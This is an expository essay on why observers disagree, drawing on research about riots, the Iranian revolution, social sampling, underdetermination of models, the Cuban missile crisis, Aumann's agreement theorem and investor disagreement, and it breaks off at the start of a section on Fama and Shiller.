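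People who take part in the same riot can give different but accurate accounts of why it spread. *A social identity model of riot diffusion* is based on interviews with 68 participants from three of the places where people rioted in England in August 2011. Some had joined because they identified with people who had rioted elsewhere. Others had mainly noticed that the police, a common enemy, were vulnerable.

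### Rival explanations of the Iranian revolution

The revolution that overthrew the Shah of Iran took more than a year and involved millions of people, and scholars have proposed at least six explanations for it. In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2004) set out to test the main ones against what Iranians said at the time and afterwards. Iran had refused him a visa in 1989, so he went to a business district of Istanbul that was popular with Iranian traders and tourists. He carried out more than a hundred interviews there, according to Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine.

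His test depends on the point that a cause such as inflation or a weak state can produce a revolution only through the people who make it. Every explanation of a revolution therefore implies something about what enough of those people thought, wanted or felt.

| Explanation | What it implies about Iranians | What Kurzman found |
|---|---|---|
| Political: the state weakened and left an opening | They protested because they sensed weakness | A few liberals said so in 1977, but in 1978, when protest became general, people still feared repression |
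| Organisational: the opposition had a network of mosques | Activists treated mosques as a resource | Leading clerics shooed protesters away, and radicals gained control of most mosques only as the movement grew |
| Cultural: Shia Islam encourages revolt and martyrdom | They drew on a familiar script | They agonised over whether to join, and invented new rituals |
| Economic: inequality, inflation, and an oil boom and bust | Those hit hardest led the way | Newly urbanised construction workers were not especially active, and much of the movement's talk had little to do with economics |

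He found confusion instead, by which he means more than ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the rules but not who will win. In October 1978 Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran of the liberal opposition, visited Ayatollah Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of elections. Khomeini refused, sure that the revolution would succeed. Bazargan was dismayed by his indifference to practical politics but admired his certainty. Khomeini's own delegates in Tehran, however, kept no minutes of their meetings in case the monarchy survived. It fell less than four months after Bazargan's visit.

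In such conditions people watched one another. A worker at a cement factory told an interviewer that he spoke up once he was certain that the people were not for the Shah. Kurzman cites surveys of a Dutch union campaign, a West German anti-nuclear movement and the East German revolution of 1989, in which people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to take part. The size of a movement therefore depends partly on how large people believe it is, and Iranians' beliefs about the revolution were among its causes.

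Kurzman concludes that no explanation may ever succeed, because an explanation makes an event look predictable in hindsight, when the people who brought it about could not predict their own actions. This goes too far, because people are often wrong about why they do things, as he acknowledges, and a doctor may later explain a fever that baffled the patient. He also quotes the historian Nikki Keddie, who compares revolutions to hurricanes, which scientists cannot forecast far ahead but could in principle trace back to their beginnings. Kurzman answers that anyone who attributes hidden motives to Iranians should provide some evidence of them. That is fair, and it weakens each of the four explanations without ruling out a better one.

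Theda Skocpol, a sociologist known for a state-centred theory of revolutions, studied the same events through evidence of how communities were organised, whereas Kurzman's evidence was what individuals remembered. *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran* (2014) quotes her view that traditional urban communities were indispensable in mobilising and sustaining resistance to the Shah, and her admission that Iran had made her think harder about the role of ideas. Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because a frightened man who cannot guess what his neighbours will do may still live in a neighbourhood that makes it easier for all of them to act.

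### Inferring a country from one's friends

Kurzman calls the anxious conversations of 1978 a form of lay social science. Iranians were in effect conducting a survey, starting with their family and friends. Psychologists have since studied this kind of inference in calmer times. They call it social sampling, which means estimating how common something is in society by thinking of the people one knows.

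Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp give an example in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*. Suppose 60 per cent of a country votes for a red party and the rest for a blue one, and people tend to mix with others like themselves. A red voter has 72 red voters among every hundred people she knows. She knows that her friends resemble her, so she leaves out the ten most like herself, all of them red. That leaves 62 red voters out of 90, or 69 per cent. She recalls only nine in ten of those red voters, which lowers her estimate to 62 per cent.

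A blue voter follows the same steps. Of every hundred people he knows, 42 are red voters. He leaves out the ten people most like himself, all of them blue, which leaves 42 red voters out of 90. After the same lapse of memory, he estimates 42 per cent. The two voters' estimates of a simple fact are now twenty points apart, and they disagree about which party is ahead, although neither has been partisan or careless and both tried to correct for the company they keep.

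The result also depends on how strongly people cluster. If the red voter's circle is 63 per cent red and the blue voter's is 56 per cent red, the same steps now give the red voter a lower estimate of her party's support (53 per cent) than the blue voter (56 per cent). Galesic and colleagues found both patterns when they asked 50 Americans and 50 Germans about ten characteristics. For six of the ten characteristics in the United States, but only two in Germany, people who had the characteristic thought it was more common than people without it did. This effect tended to be larger for characteristics on which people were more similar to their friends.

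A larger study suggests that people know their own social circles fairly well. The same three researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,646 Dutch people for *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments* (2012). Participants estimated how matters such as income, health and quarrels with a partner were distributed across the country and, three months later, among the people they met in person. Because the sample was representative, everyone's circles taken together should roughly match the country, and they did. On all ten subjects, participants' descriptions of their circles were on average closer to the national facts than their estimates for the country. For quarrels with a partner, the typical error was 3 percentage points for circles and 13 for the country.

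Such differences can affect people's political views. In *Why Wealthier People Think People Are Wealthier, and Why It Matters*, Dawtry, Sutton and Sibley (2015) asked 305 Americans about their household income, the incomes of people they knew, and incomes across the country. Richer participants reported richer acquaintances (a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match), and those with richer acquaintances thought the country was richer (0.34). People who thought the country was richer were slightly less supportive of redistribution (−0.18).

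These links are modest, and everyone answered the question about acquaintances first, which may have influenced their answers about the nation. Participants' political leanings had almost no relation to how rich they thought the country was (−0.01), so partisanship does not explain those estimates. But support for redistribution was much more closely related to conservatism (−0.57) than to the estimates. What people saw around them affected their picture of the country more clearly than it affected their views on redistribution.

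All these studies relied on people's own descriptions of their friends. Giese and Hoffmann (2023), in *Socializing social sampling models*, checked such descriptions by recruiting nearly all of a class of 112 first-year psychology students in Germany and asking each of them about their own habits and everyone else's. Early in the year, students thought their acquaintances had about 7.5 alcoholic drinks a week, while those acquaintances reported about 5.6. They thought their acquaintances studied for 7 hours a week outside class, while the reported figure was 11. Some students may have lied about their drinking, but people apparently misjudge those they know as well as the wider population. A statistical model in which students drew on the entire class also fitted their estimates better than one that confined them to their friends. That result may not apply to a whole country, where people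 can't all run into one another as they can in a class of 112.

Partial observations can be informative when enough of them are combined. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that pollsters predict elections better by asking people how their acquaintances will vote than by asking how they themselves will vote. Each respondent sees only a small part of the electorate, but different respondents see different parts. This works because votes can be counted and added up, but there is no similar way to average Le Bon's and Reicher's accounts of crowds.

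### Why a chair is different

Nobody sees the whole of a chair either. From the front, a viewer sees the seat and two legs and infers the back legs. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist, described perception as unconscious inference for this kind of reason. Popper added that nobody can take in every property of even a small thing, so all observation is selective. If relying on inference were enough to make something intangible, chairs would be intangible too, and the premise would not distinguish society from ordinary objects.

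A chair differs from a mass movement in what two people can do when they disagree about it. They can point to the chair to make sure they are talking about the same thing, and walk around it so that each sees what the other saw. They can also act on it, for example by sitting down, and someone who believed that the back legs were missing would quickly find out otherwise.

A protest movement does badly on all three counts. One person points to a march, another to a manifesto, and a third to a burning car, and each calls it the movement. Changing places takes months, and by then the movement has become something else. A government can try an action, such as arresting the leaders or giving way, but it cannot try both on the same movement and compare the results. Whatever it does may also change the movement it was trying to understand, as the police charge does.

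Processes are intangible to different degrees, depending mostly on their size, how long they last, and whether they stay the same long enough to be observed again. Social processes are not always more intangible than natural ones. A newcomer to a committee of five can watch everyone at once and propose a motion to see what happens, but nobody can see the Earth's climate whole. Astronomers cannot walk around a star or do anything to it, but they can observe the same one night after night, which was enough to let them measure their disagreements about timing.

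A crowd in a square falls somewhere in the middle, since everyone can point to it and a drone can fly over it. If the three tests identify the right difference, a second look should reduce disagreement about the crowd's size much more than disagreement about its character. Researchers could check this by showing several groups the same march, each from a different street corner, and asking how many people were there and what they wanted. The groups would then exchange footage and answer again.

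## How the same facts support different abstractions

Suppose groups who filmed a march from different street corners shared all their footage with each other. They might still disagree about what kind of movement it was. The third premise is that they could disagree without anyone making a mistake, because the available evidence fits two or more models equally well, a situation philosophers call underdetermination.

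### What an abstraction keeps and drops

Abstraction means keeping some features of a situation and dropping the rest, so that different situations count as the same. An analyst who records only whether a district lost a factory puts a town that lost a shipyard in the same group as a town that lost a biscuit factory. She may know much more about both, but she leaves it out because she thinks it made no difference to how people voted.

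Abstraction is different from ignorance. If an analyst doesn't know which factory closed, telling her solves the problem. Abstraction is also different from generalisation, which extends a claim from observed cases to unobserved ones. Before the analyst can generalise that governments lose votes when factories close, she has to decide what counts as a factory closure. Falsification is different again, because it would mean recording a closure where the factory was still open. An abstraction can mislead people just as badly, even though every entry in the analyst's table is true.

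*Consciousness of abstraction*, an essay on the ideas of the writer Alfred Korzybski, describes abstraction as a ladder on which each step leaves out more detail. The senses pick up only a little of what is there, and recognising a cat means ignoring what distinguishes it from other cats. In the comments, readers argue over whether people find categories in the world or make them. One suggests that the chemical elements are real divisions in nature, shoe sizes are not, and planets are somewhere in between. A factory closure is closer to a shoe size, because somebody has to decide how many jobs must go before it counts as one.

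In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic argument that social scientists cannot avoid such choices. Even a single event has endlessly many aspects, he wrote, so nobody could describe it completely. Knowing more laws of behaviour would not help, because laws do not show which of an event's countless causes deserve attention. Investigators decide that according to what they and their culture find significant. Weber was a new editor of a journal that studied social life mainly from its economic side, and he defended this one-sidedness as deliberate. He objected only to the claim that economic causes explained everything.

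Weber thought that an investigator's interests determine the question, but that a sound answer should convince even a reader in China who cared nothing for European ideals.

His argument does not fully support the premise. If one historian studies a strike's effect on wages and another studies its hymns, both may be right, and neither has reason to object to the other. Underdetermination requires models that fit the same facts but give different answers to the same question.

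### Ten districts and two explanations

Suppose ten districts have just voted. A large factory had closed in some of them (A), and many people had moved into some of them (B).

| Districts | Factory closed (A) | New arrivals (B) | Swung to the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 to 8 | No | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

Two analysts study the same table of ten districts. One says that closures cause the swing, and her rule fails only in district 10. The other says that new arrivals cause it, and his rule fails only in district 9. Each can attribute the one exception to a scandal or a strong local candidate. The other eight districts give no reason to prefer either rule, because each has both closures and new arrivals or has neither.

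In an eleventh district with a closed factory but few new arrivals, the closures analyst expects a swing and the arrivals analyst does not. They also disagree about what would have happened if the factories in districts 1 to 4 had stayed open. The closures analyst thinks the challenger would have gained nothing, while the arrivals analyst thinks the challenger would have gained anyway. A worried government would therefore get different advice from them, although their rules have equally good records.

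The rule "either one causes a swing" fits all ten districts. It is the only rule based on A and B alone that does, because the table includes every combination of the two. It supports the closures analyst about the eleventh district and the arrivals analyst about what would have happened in districts 1 to 4.

An analyst might still prefer a rule that fits less well, because a rule with two features is harder to apply, remember and explain. Suppose she counts one point against a rule for each district it gets wrong and *c* points for each feature it uses, then chooses the rule with the lowest score. Each single-cause rule scores 1 + *c*, and the combined rule scores 2*c*. A rule that ignores both features and predicts a swing everywhere gets four districts wrong and scores 4. If *c* is less than 1, the combined rule is best. If *c* is between 1 and 3, the two single-cause rules tie for the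 lowest score, and her choice may depend on whether she happens to know district 9 or district 10 better.

Anyone willing to use two features can settle this dispute, so the table alone is weak support for the premise. A third feature would make the case stronger. Suppose all six districts that swung had lost their local newspaper, while the other four had kept theirs. "Losing the newspaper causes a swing" also fits all ten districts, and it uses only one feature. If the eleventh district still has its newspaper, this rule predicts no swing there, while "either one" predicts a swing.

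### Why people settle on different features

*Belief polarization in a complex world* (Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia, 2021) presents a model in which some rule gets every case right and everyone sees cases drawn at random from the same source. Each person chooses the rule with the lowest total of errors and penalties for complexity. People who had seen enough cases would agree almost completely if there were no penalty for complexity, but the penalty means that in some situations two people can end up far apart however many cases they see. In the situation constructed for the proof, there is at least a one in four chance that two people's best rules will disagree about more than a sixth of all cases.

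In one example, an outcome depends about equally on ten features, but a person can track only seven. Any two people must track at least four of the same features, but each may track three that the other ignores. Small differences in the cases they have seen can determine which features each person tracks. Someone who has seen more cases where scientific evidence mattered may track that, while someone else tracks politics, and the two may then disagree about climate change.

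The result depends on several features being about equally useful. If one were much better than the rest, everyone would keep it. The proof shows only that such situations are possible, but Haghtalab and colleagues point to a real example in American housing data. When researchers ran a statistical procedure that drops weak predictors on different random samples, it kept very different sets of predictors.

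They also prove that a small, carefully chosen change in the mix of cases can bring people into agreement. One more district like district 9 would break the tie between the two analysts in favour of closures, although that rule would still be wrong about district 10. The remedy generally has this drawback because it works by steering people towards a simpler and less accurate rule. Whoever applies it must also know which rules people are considering and how strongly they prefer simpler ones.

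*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulates people who make predictions and pay for each feature they follow. From time to time, a person replays up to 300 past rounds without one of her features and drops that feature if she would have earned more. Two people who follow the same features and make the best use of them will always predict the same thing, while people who follow different features tend to be wrong in different cases.

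### Errors that come from leaving things out

Economists usually treat a person's information as a measurement with some error, like an astronomer's timing of a star. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, call this a generated signal. They contrast it with an interpreted signal, which is a prediction someone makes from the features she considers, as an analyst does when making a forecast for a district. Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, give the example of valuing a car by its age, mileage, type and condition. Anyone who does this will give the same value to all cars that match on those four features, however else they differ.

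The theory of interpreted signals assumes that the full set of features determines the outcome, and that each observer sees some of those features and predicts the most likely outcome given them. It is often reasonable to assume that observers' errors are unrelated when signals are generated, but almost never when they are interpreted. For yes-or-no predictions from interpreted signals, Wellman and colleagues report that the assumption holds for only one pattern of outcomes, and only if each observer misses exactly one feature, a different one for each observer, which they call very unrealistic.

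Hong and Page also show that when interpreted signals are independent, one observer tends to be right where the other is wrong. Suppose closures and arrivals each affect 40 of 100 districts, independently of each other. Then 16 districts have both, 24 have only closures, 24 have only arrivals and 36 have neither. If either cause is enough to produce a swing, the closures analyst is wrong only in the 24 districts with arrivals alone, and the arrivals analyst is wrong only in the 24 with closures alone. Each is right in 76 districts, but both are right in only 52. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right in about 58.

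The observers are never wrong about the same district, which matters when their models are averaged. It also makes their disagreements useful to them, because whenever they disagree about a district, one of them has left out a cause. By contrast, two astronomers who disagree about a star learn only that at least one of them has mistimed it.

### What happens when they talk

The analysts could tell each other what they think, which works well in the standard theory. That theory assumes that people start with the same prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that such people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing just because they have different information.

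Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, keep most of this theory but let each person's model include only some of the variables. Each person treats the other variables as irrelevant, except as clues to the ones in her model. In other respects these people are ideal reasoners. They know exactly how often the event they are predicting follows each combination of their own variables. They also announce their probabilities honestly and revise them over repeated rounds, but their beliefs still need not converge.

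The ten districts show why, if we treat their proportions as long-run frequencies. All five districts with factory closures swung, and so did one of the five without. The closures analyst therefore gives a 100 per cent chance of a swing where a factory has closed and 20 per cent where none has. The arrivals analyst gives the same figures for districts where many people have arrived and where few have. For the eleventh district, the closures analyst says 100 per cent and the arrivals analyst says 20. He can work out from her answer that a factory has closed there, but he thinks closures are irrelevant. He already knows that few people have arrived, so he stays at 20 per cent, and exchanging estimates again changes neither answer.

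Agreement can be misleading too. In a district with neither closures nor arrivals, both analysts say 20 per cent, although none of the four such districts swung. Someone who followed both features would say zero, which no average of the two analysts' answers can produce. Mailath and Samuelson prove that such cases must exist if people's models have no variables in common, every combination of the variables' values is possible, and all the variables together are just enough to determine the outcome.

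They also find that disagreement has limits. Because everyone's probabilities match the true frequencies for the variables they follow, two people can never become certain of opposite things. People whose models have enough in common also reach similar beliefs, even if the rest of their models is unusual.

There is some evidence that experts keep their models, as the arrivals analyst does even though he could ask his colleague why she is so sure and start following closures himself. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén of 75 professional forecasters who predicted US inflation for the years 2007 to 2014. The forecasters seemed to update much as Bayes' rule requires, but with different models, and they kept disagreeing. They did so less in crisis years, so their models were not completely fixed.

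### Three models of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the blockade three times, using a different model each time. He argued that a model determines where an analyst looks for evidence and what the analyst can find there.

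| Model | What it picks out | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | A unified government with goals and options | Why was this a reasonable choice, given the strategic problem? |
| Organisational process | Large organisations and their routines | Which organisations produced this action, and by what procedures? |
| Bureaucratic politics | Officials with different aims, positions and power | Who bargained with whom, and how did this result emerge? |

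Allison thought that most analysts used the rational policy model, largely without realising it. One of his examples is Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's explanation of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to overcome the American lead in strategic weapons, because far fewer medium-range missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba and the Soviet Union had also sent more expensive, longer-range missiles. This inference assumes that somebody chose the whole deployment for a single purpose. If several organisations had each contributed what they normally supply, the size of the deployment would be much weaker evidence of Soviet aims.

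A model can also make events seem puzzling. In 1967, President Johnson found it paradoxical that the Soviet Union was deploying missile defences while its relations with the United States were improving. Allison points out that this is puzzling only to someone who expects a government to act like one consistent person. If different organisations or officials were responsible for the two policies, there may be no inconsistency to explain.

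The models often complement each other, and more than one can be correct, because they explain different parts of the same events. The routines of the intelligence agencies help explain why the Americans found the missiles in mid-October rather than weeks earlier. The rational policy model explains why a president who had just learned of them might choose a blockade, which was stronger than a protest but less dangerous than an air strike.

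Two models of the same events conflict when they imply different answers to the same question. Under the rational policy model, another president with other advisers would probably have made much the same decision in the Cuban missile crisis. Under the bureaucratic politics model, he might not have, because the decision depended on who took part and how much influence they had. The crisis can't be repeated with different people, so observers can't directly test which answer is right.

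Allison makes a similar point with chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that a single player is choosing them to win. After several games, he might suspect that separate organisations are each moving their own pieces by routine, or that several players are bargaining over every move. All three ideas may fit most of the moves. The observer can tell them apart when the best move is not the routine one, but this takes several games.

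Allison's study is better evidence for underdetermination than for the effects of training. He applied all three models himself, so the study does not show that people with different backgrounds would have arrived at different models. The models may also be too loose. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of each in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that all three need substantial reformulation. Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and argued that the book neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. A loose model can fit almost anything because its user can adjust it afterwards. Some of the underdetermination in this case may therefore come from vague models, and sharper predictions would reduce it.

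### When more data or a richer model helps

Analysts who collected more data and included more features would sometimes eventually agree. For example, "either one" was a richer model than its two rivals, and it resolved the dispute between them.

More data help when they include cases for which the models make different predictions. A thousand more districts with both closures and arrivals, or with neither, would support both analysts' models equally, but a few more with closures alone could favour one model over the other. A government could create cases that distinguish the models by subsidising struggling factories in districts chosen at random. Classic theorems cited in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) show that a long shared record can also bring people's views closer together under certain conditions.

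Sometimes the cases needed to separate two causes do not exist. If factories closed in every place where many people had arrived, and nowhere else, observers could not separate the effects of the closures from those of the arrivals, however many districts they studied. A model with more features also needs more cases. Two yes-or-no features divide districts into four kinds, and each additional feature doubles the number. Nine features give 512 kinds, but the US House of Representatives has only 435 districts, so at least 77 kinds would have no district. A model that described every district in full detail would fit each past result perfectly but give no guidance about the next one.

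Mailath and Samuelson argue that any finite set of data fits infinitely many models, and that there are always more variables to consider. This is true, but most of those models are absurd and nobody believes them. In practice, the evidence only has to distinguish between the models people actually hold, and in many disputes it can.

More data can make a disagreement firmer if people classify the same cases differently. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine two such people who pool their experience almost equally, each giving 50.001 per cent of the weight to their own cases and 49.999 per cent to the other person's. If each must answer yes or no for every kind of case, both will keep almost exactly the views they started with, and this becomes more likely as they see more cases. If they could answer with probabilities instead, both would say about fifty-fifty wherever their experiences conflicted,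 and they would hardly disagree.

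## Markets: disagreement among people who have the same news

Markets offer a good chance to separate disagreement due to information from disagreement due to models, because any investor can read a listed company's earnings within seconds of their publication. Trading rises sharply on the days when companies announce earnings and stays high for several weeks, as Cookson and Niessner (2016) pointed out in an early draft of *Why Don't We Agree?*. If investors disagreed only because some knew more than others, an announcement that reached them all should instead bring their opinions together and leave them little to trade about.

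### Aumann's theorem and the puzzle of trade

The puzzle goes back to Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which contains a proof about two people who have the same prior but may have seen quite different evidence. Each has a posterior, the probability they give a claim after seeing their evidence. Aumann proved that the two posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge. This means that both people know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their posteriors and trust each other meet this condition.

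Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, one exchange may not be enough, because someone who says "two thirds" may have seen one head in one toss or three heads in four. They would have to keep revising and exchanging estimates until they agreed.

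The proof runs roughly as follows. If the two posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of possible situations that both people know they are in, and each person's posterior is the same throughout that set. Suppose hers is two thirds and his is one third. Averaging her posterior over the set gives the claim a probability of two thirds, while averaging his gives one third. But they share a prior, so the claim can have only one probability over that set, and the two posteriors can't differ.

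In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey reached a similar conclusion about trade. As *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) states their result, if traders share a common prior and have already made all the trades that benefit everyone, they cannot use public or private information to find a new trade that both would accept. When good news reaches people who interpret it identically, they raise their valuations together, so the price rises and nobody has a reason to trade. Private information does not help much, because an offer to sell suggests that the seller knows something bad, and a buyer who shares her prior will take that into account.

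People also trade for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as needing a deposit for a house. But such needs are unlikely to be more common on the day a company reports its earnings, so they probably don't explain why so many people trade that day.

### Two investors and one report

Suppose two investors each give a company a 50 per cent chance of being financially sound. The company then reports that it has borrowed heavily to build a factory. The first investor thinks a sound company is three times as likely as an unsound one to make such a report, because banks check a borrower's books before they lend. The second thinks a sound company is half as likely as an unsound one to make it, because struggling companies often gamble on expansion.

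Under Bayes' rule, each investor multiplies the odds that the firm is sound by that ratio. The first investor's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1 (a probability of 75 per cent), and the second's fall from 1:1 to 1:2 (33 per cent). If a share will be worth £100 when the firm is sound and nothing otherwise, both investors valued it at £50 before the report and could not both expect to gain from a sale. Now the first values it at £75 and the second at £33, so if the second sells to the first at £54, each expects to gain about £21.

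As with the two election analysts, exchanging estimates would not change either investor's answer, because both already know what the report said. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because a prior in his sense includes both how likely the claim is and how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true or false. The investors agree about the firm's chances but disagree about what a sound firm would do, so they do not have a common prior in his sense.

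More news of the same kind would push them further apart. If five such reports arrived and both investors treated each one as separate evidence, the first would be 99.6 per cent sure that the firm was sound and the second only 3 per cent sure. But by checking which of several hundred firms failed after issuing similar reports, they could find that at least one of them had the ratio wrong. They might still argue about which of those firms resembled this one.

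This kind of disagreement can also raise prices. *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1996) models traders who are still learning how an asset's dividends behave. A trader may pay more than she thinks the dividends are worth because she hopes to resell the asset to someone more optimistic. Small differences in priors can produce a large premium, which may help explain the pricing of newly issued shares.

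### Trading around earnings announcements

Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, looked for differences in how investors interpret the same news by studying the relation between trading volume and price changes around public announcements. Such differences readily explain heavy trading with almost no change in price, because investors who become more optimistic can buy from those who become more pessimistic at roughly the old price. This kind of trading is hard to explain if everyone interprets the news identically. Kandel and Pearson concluded that the pattern in the data did not fit identical interpretation.

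They then checked this against earnings forecasts by brokerage analysts. If two analysts interpret an announcement the same way, it should not make the optimist raise her forecast and the pessimist lower his. The analysts' revisions also seemed inconsistent with identical interpretation. *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, a later study of analysts' forecasts by Bamber, Barron and Stober, supported the argument about heavy trading with small price changes. According to a literature summary in *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024), a 1999 study by Kandel and Zilberfarb found that inflation forecasters interpreted the same information differently.

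All these studies infer how people interpreted the news from what they did afterwards. Investors who have all seen an announcement may still have read different commentary on it. In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins found that investors, including professionals, sort themselves into groups that see different information, and that this sorting is associated with more trading. Differences in information could therefore account for part of the apparent difference between investors' models.

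To separate disagreement caused by different information from disagreement caused by different models, researchers need to know how each investor thinks as well as what each concludes. Cookson and Niessner (2020), in *Why Don't We Agree?*, studied StockTwits, a social network where investors state their approach when they join. Technical investors, for instance, look for patterns in price charts, while fundamental investors study a company's earnings and finances. Cookson and Niessner treated disagreement about a share among investors with the same approach as a sign of different information, and disagreement between approaches as a sign of different models. If every technical investor is optimistic about a share and every fundamental investor is pessimistic, all the disagreement is between approaches, whereas if both groups are evenly split, all of it is within them.

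The final sample contained 1,442,051 messages from 12,029 users between January 2013 and September 2014, according to Bhasin's (2020) summary for the CFA Institute. Overall disagreement was split evenly between disagreement within investment approaches and disagreement between them, but disagreement within approaches was associated with 2.5 to 4 times as much trading volume. Disagreement accounted for nearly a third of the extra trading around earnings announcements. In *Investor Disagreement* (2023), Cookson and Niessner found that both kinds of disagreement were still related to trading in data up to 2021, and that the relation was still stronger for disagreement within approaches.

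The split is only approximate. Two technical investors may interpret the same chart differently, and this difference in models would be counted as a difference in information. A fundamental investor may also look up figures that a technical investor ignores, and this difference in information would be counted as a difference in models. The 2016 draft partly checks for this second problem. If fundamental investors had found the news before the others, they should have posted first after an earnings announcement. Instead, messages followed a similar pattern whatever the users' approach.

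Cookson and Niessner changed their emphasis between versions. In the draft, they stressed that better public information would not remove the disagreement that comes from models, whereas in the published paper they conclude that differences in information matter more for trading. Both claims can be true, but the even split is more relevant to the argument about observers, because it suggests that models account for much of investors' disagreement even if they account for less of their trading. The study does not show that training produced those models, since users chose their own approaches.

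### What a rise in interest rates will do

Researchers can hold information constant more directly by giving everyone in a survey the same facts and asking what will follow. Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues did this with about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2022). Participants learned the current rates of unemployment and inflation, then forecast both, once for a year without any shock and once for a year with one. The difference between the two forecasts shows the effect a person expects the shock to have, apart from general optimism or gloom.

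In one case, the US central bank unexpectedly raises its interest rate by half a percentage point although its view of the economy has not changed.

| Expected effect of the rate rise | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Unemployment does not change | 12% | 16% |
| Unemployment falls | 15% | 33% |
| Inflation rises | 19% | 57% |
| Inflation falls | 72% | 30% |

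Households and experts mostly expect inflation to move in opposite directions. When Andre and colleagues asked people what came to mind, households were more likely than experts to think that firms pay more to borrow and pass this on in higher prices. Experts were more likely to think that more expensive loans discourage spending and investment, which holds prices down. Both effects can occur at once, and a person's forecast depends on which one they think of or consider larger.

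Some of these differences are correlated with personal history. People who had worked for military suppliers were more likely to think that higher defence spending would create demand for workers, and expected a larger fall in unemployment. People who had lived through the oil crisis of the 1970s were more likely to think of rising costs when asked about a jump in the oil price. The first premise would predict these correlations, but they cannot show that experience caused the differences. Partisanship also affects what people expect of the economy.

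In an experiment within the same project, Andre and colleagues prompted a new group of households to think about demand, and these households predicted less inflation after a rise in interest rates. If a short prompt can change someone's forecast, people may build a model from whatever comes to mind rather than rely on a fixed one. Training could still determine what comes to mind without a prompt. It would then produce tendencies that vary with the situation, and a brief survey could exaggerate how firmly people hold their views.

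### What old news says about future returns

In a later project, *Mental Models of the Stock Market* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026), Peter Andre, Philipp Schirmer and Johannes Wohlfart asked people to compare pairs of imaginary news stories. In one story, Nike had announced four weeks earlier that it was keeping its supplier. In the other, also four weeks earlier, it had announced a partnership that would cut the cost of its raw materials by a fifth. Participants said in which case a share bought today would earn more over the next year, a question to which standard finance theory gives a definite answer, and explained why.

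If markets are efficient, meaning that prices already reflect public information, old news should not affect the return investors expect from a share unless it changes how risky the share is. Suppose a share costs £100 and investors expect it to be worth £110 in a year, including dividends. Good news raises the expected value to £121, and the price rises at once to £110. Someone who buys four weeks later pays £110 for something expected to be worth £121, and still expects to earn 10 per cent. Someone who thinks only about the company's higher earnings will expect to earn more.

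The next table gives the share of each group in the 2024 version of the study that expected higher returns after the good news. It also gives the share who, across the good and bad news versions, explained their answers by the company's improved earnings or prospects without allowing for the higher price.

| Group | Expected higher returns | Reasoned from earnings or prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experts in finance | At most 33% | 9% |
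| German fund managers | 58% | 35% |
| US financial advisers | 63% | 64% |
| US retail investors | 75% | 69% |
| US general public | 65% | 52% |

Among the academics, 77 per cent cited market efficiency or risk to explain their answers. The fund managers, who worked for two firms that each manage hundreds of billions of euros, were divided even though they had all just read the same two paragraphs. About a third cited efficiency, another third cited earnings, and 19 per cent thought the market had overreacted or underreacted to the news.

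The stories were imaginary, so a further test used real news about Siemens Energy, a German company. Half of 484 American participants read about a large wind power deal it had announced some months before, and the other half read that it had withdrawn its profit forecast. Those who read the good news predicted a return over the next year 6.4 percentage points higher than the other half did. Participants also divided £100 between the share and a savings bond, knowing that the researchers would pay some of them according to the result. Those who read the good news put 26.7 percentage points more into the share.

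The explanation changed between versions of the study. The 2024 version reported that 88 per cent of people, when asked what had happened to the price since the news, said that it had risen, yet they still predicted higher returns. A short lesson on how prices come to reflect expected earnings had more effect, reducing the share who made this prediction from 77 to 60 per cent. The 2024 version therefore concluded that most households lacked the concept of an equilibrium price. The published version attributes the result to inattention. People know that the price has risen but do not consider that buyers now pay more for the same future income, because investment problems usually come in a form that hides this. On the newer account, the difference between experts and households is closer to the first premise, since it depends on what people notice.

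### How Fama and Shiller explain the same prices

In 2013 Eugene Fama, Robert Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen shared the Nobel prize in economics. Fama and Shiller both knew the history of American share prices as well as anyone. Yet Fama is the economist most closely associated with the view that markets are efficient, while Shiller is known for arguing that moods and fashions drive prices far from what shares are worth.

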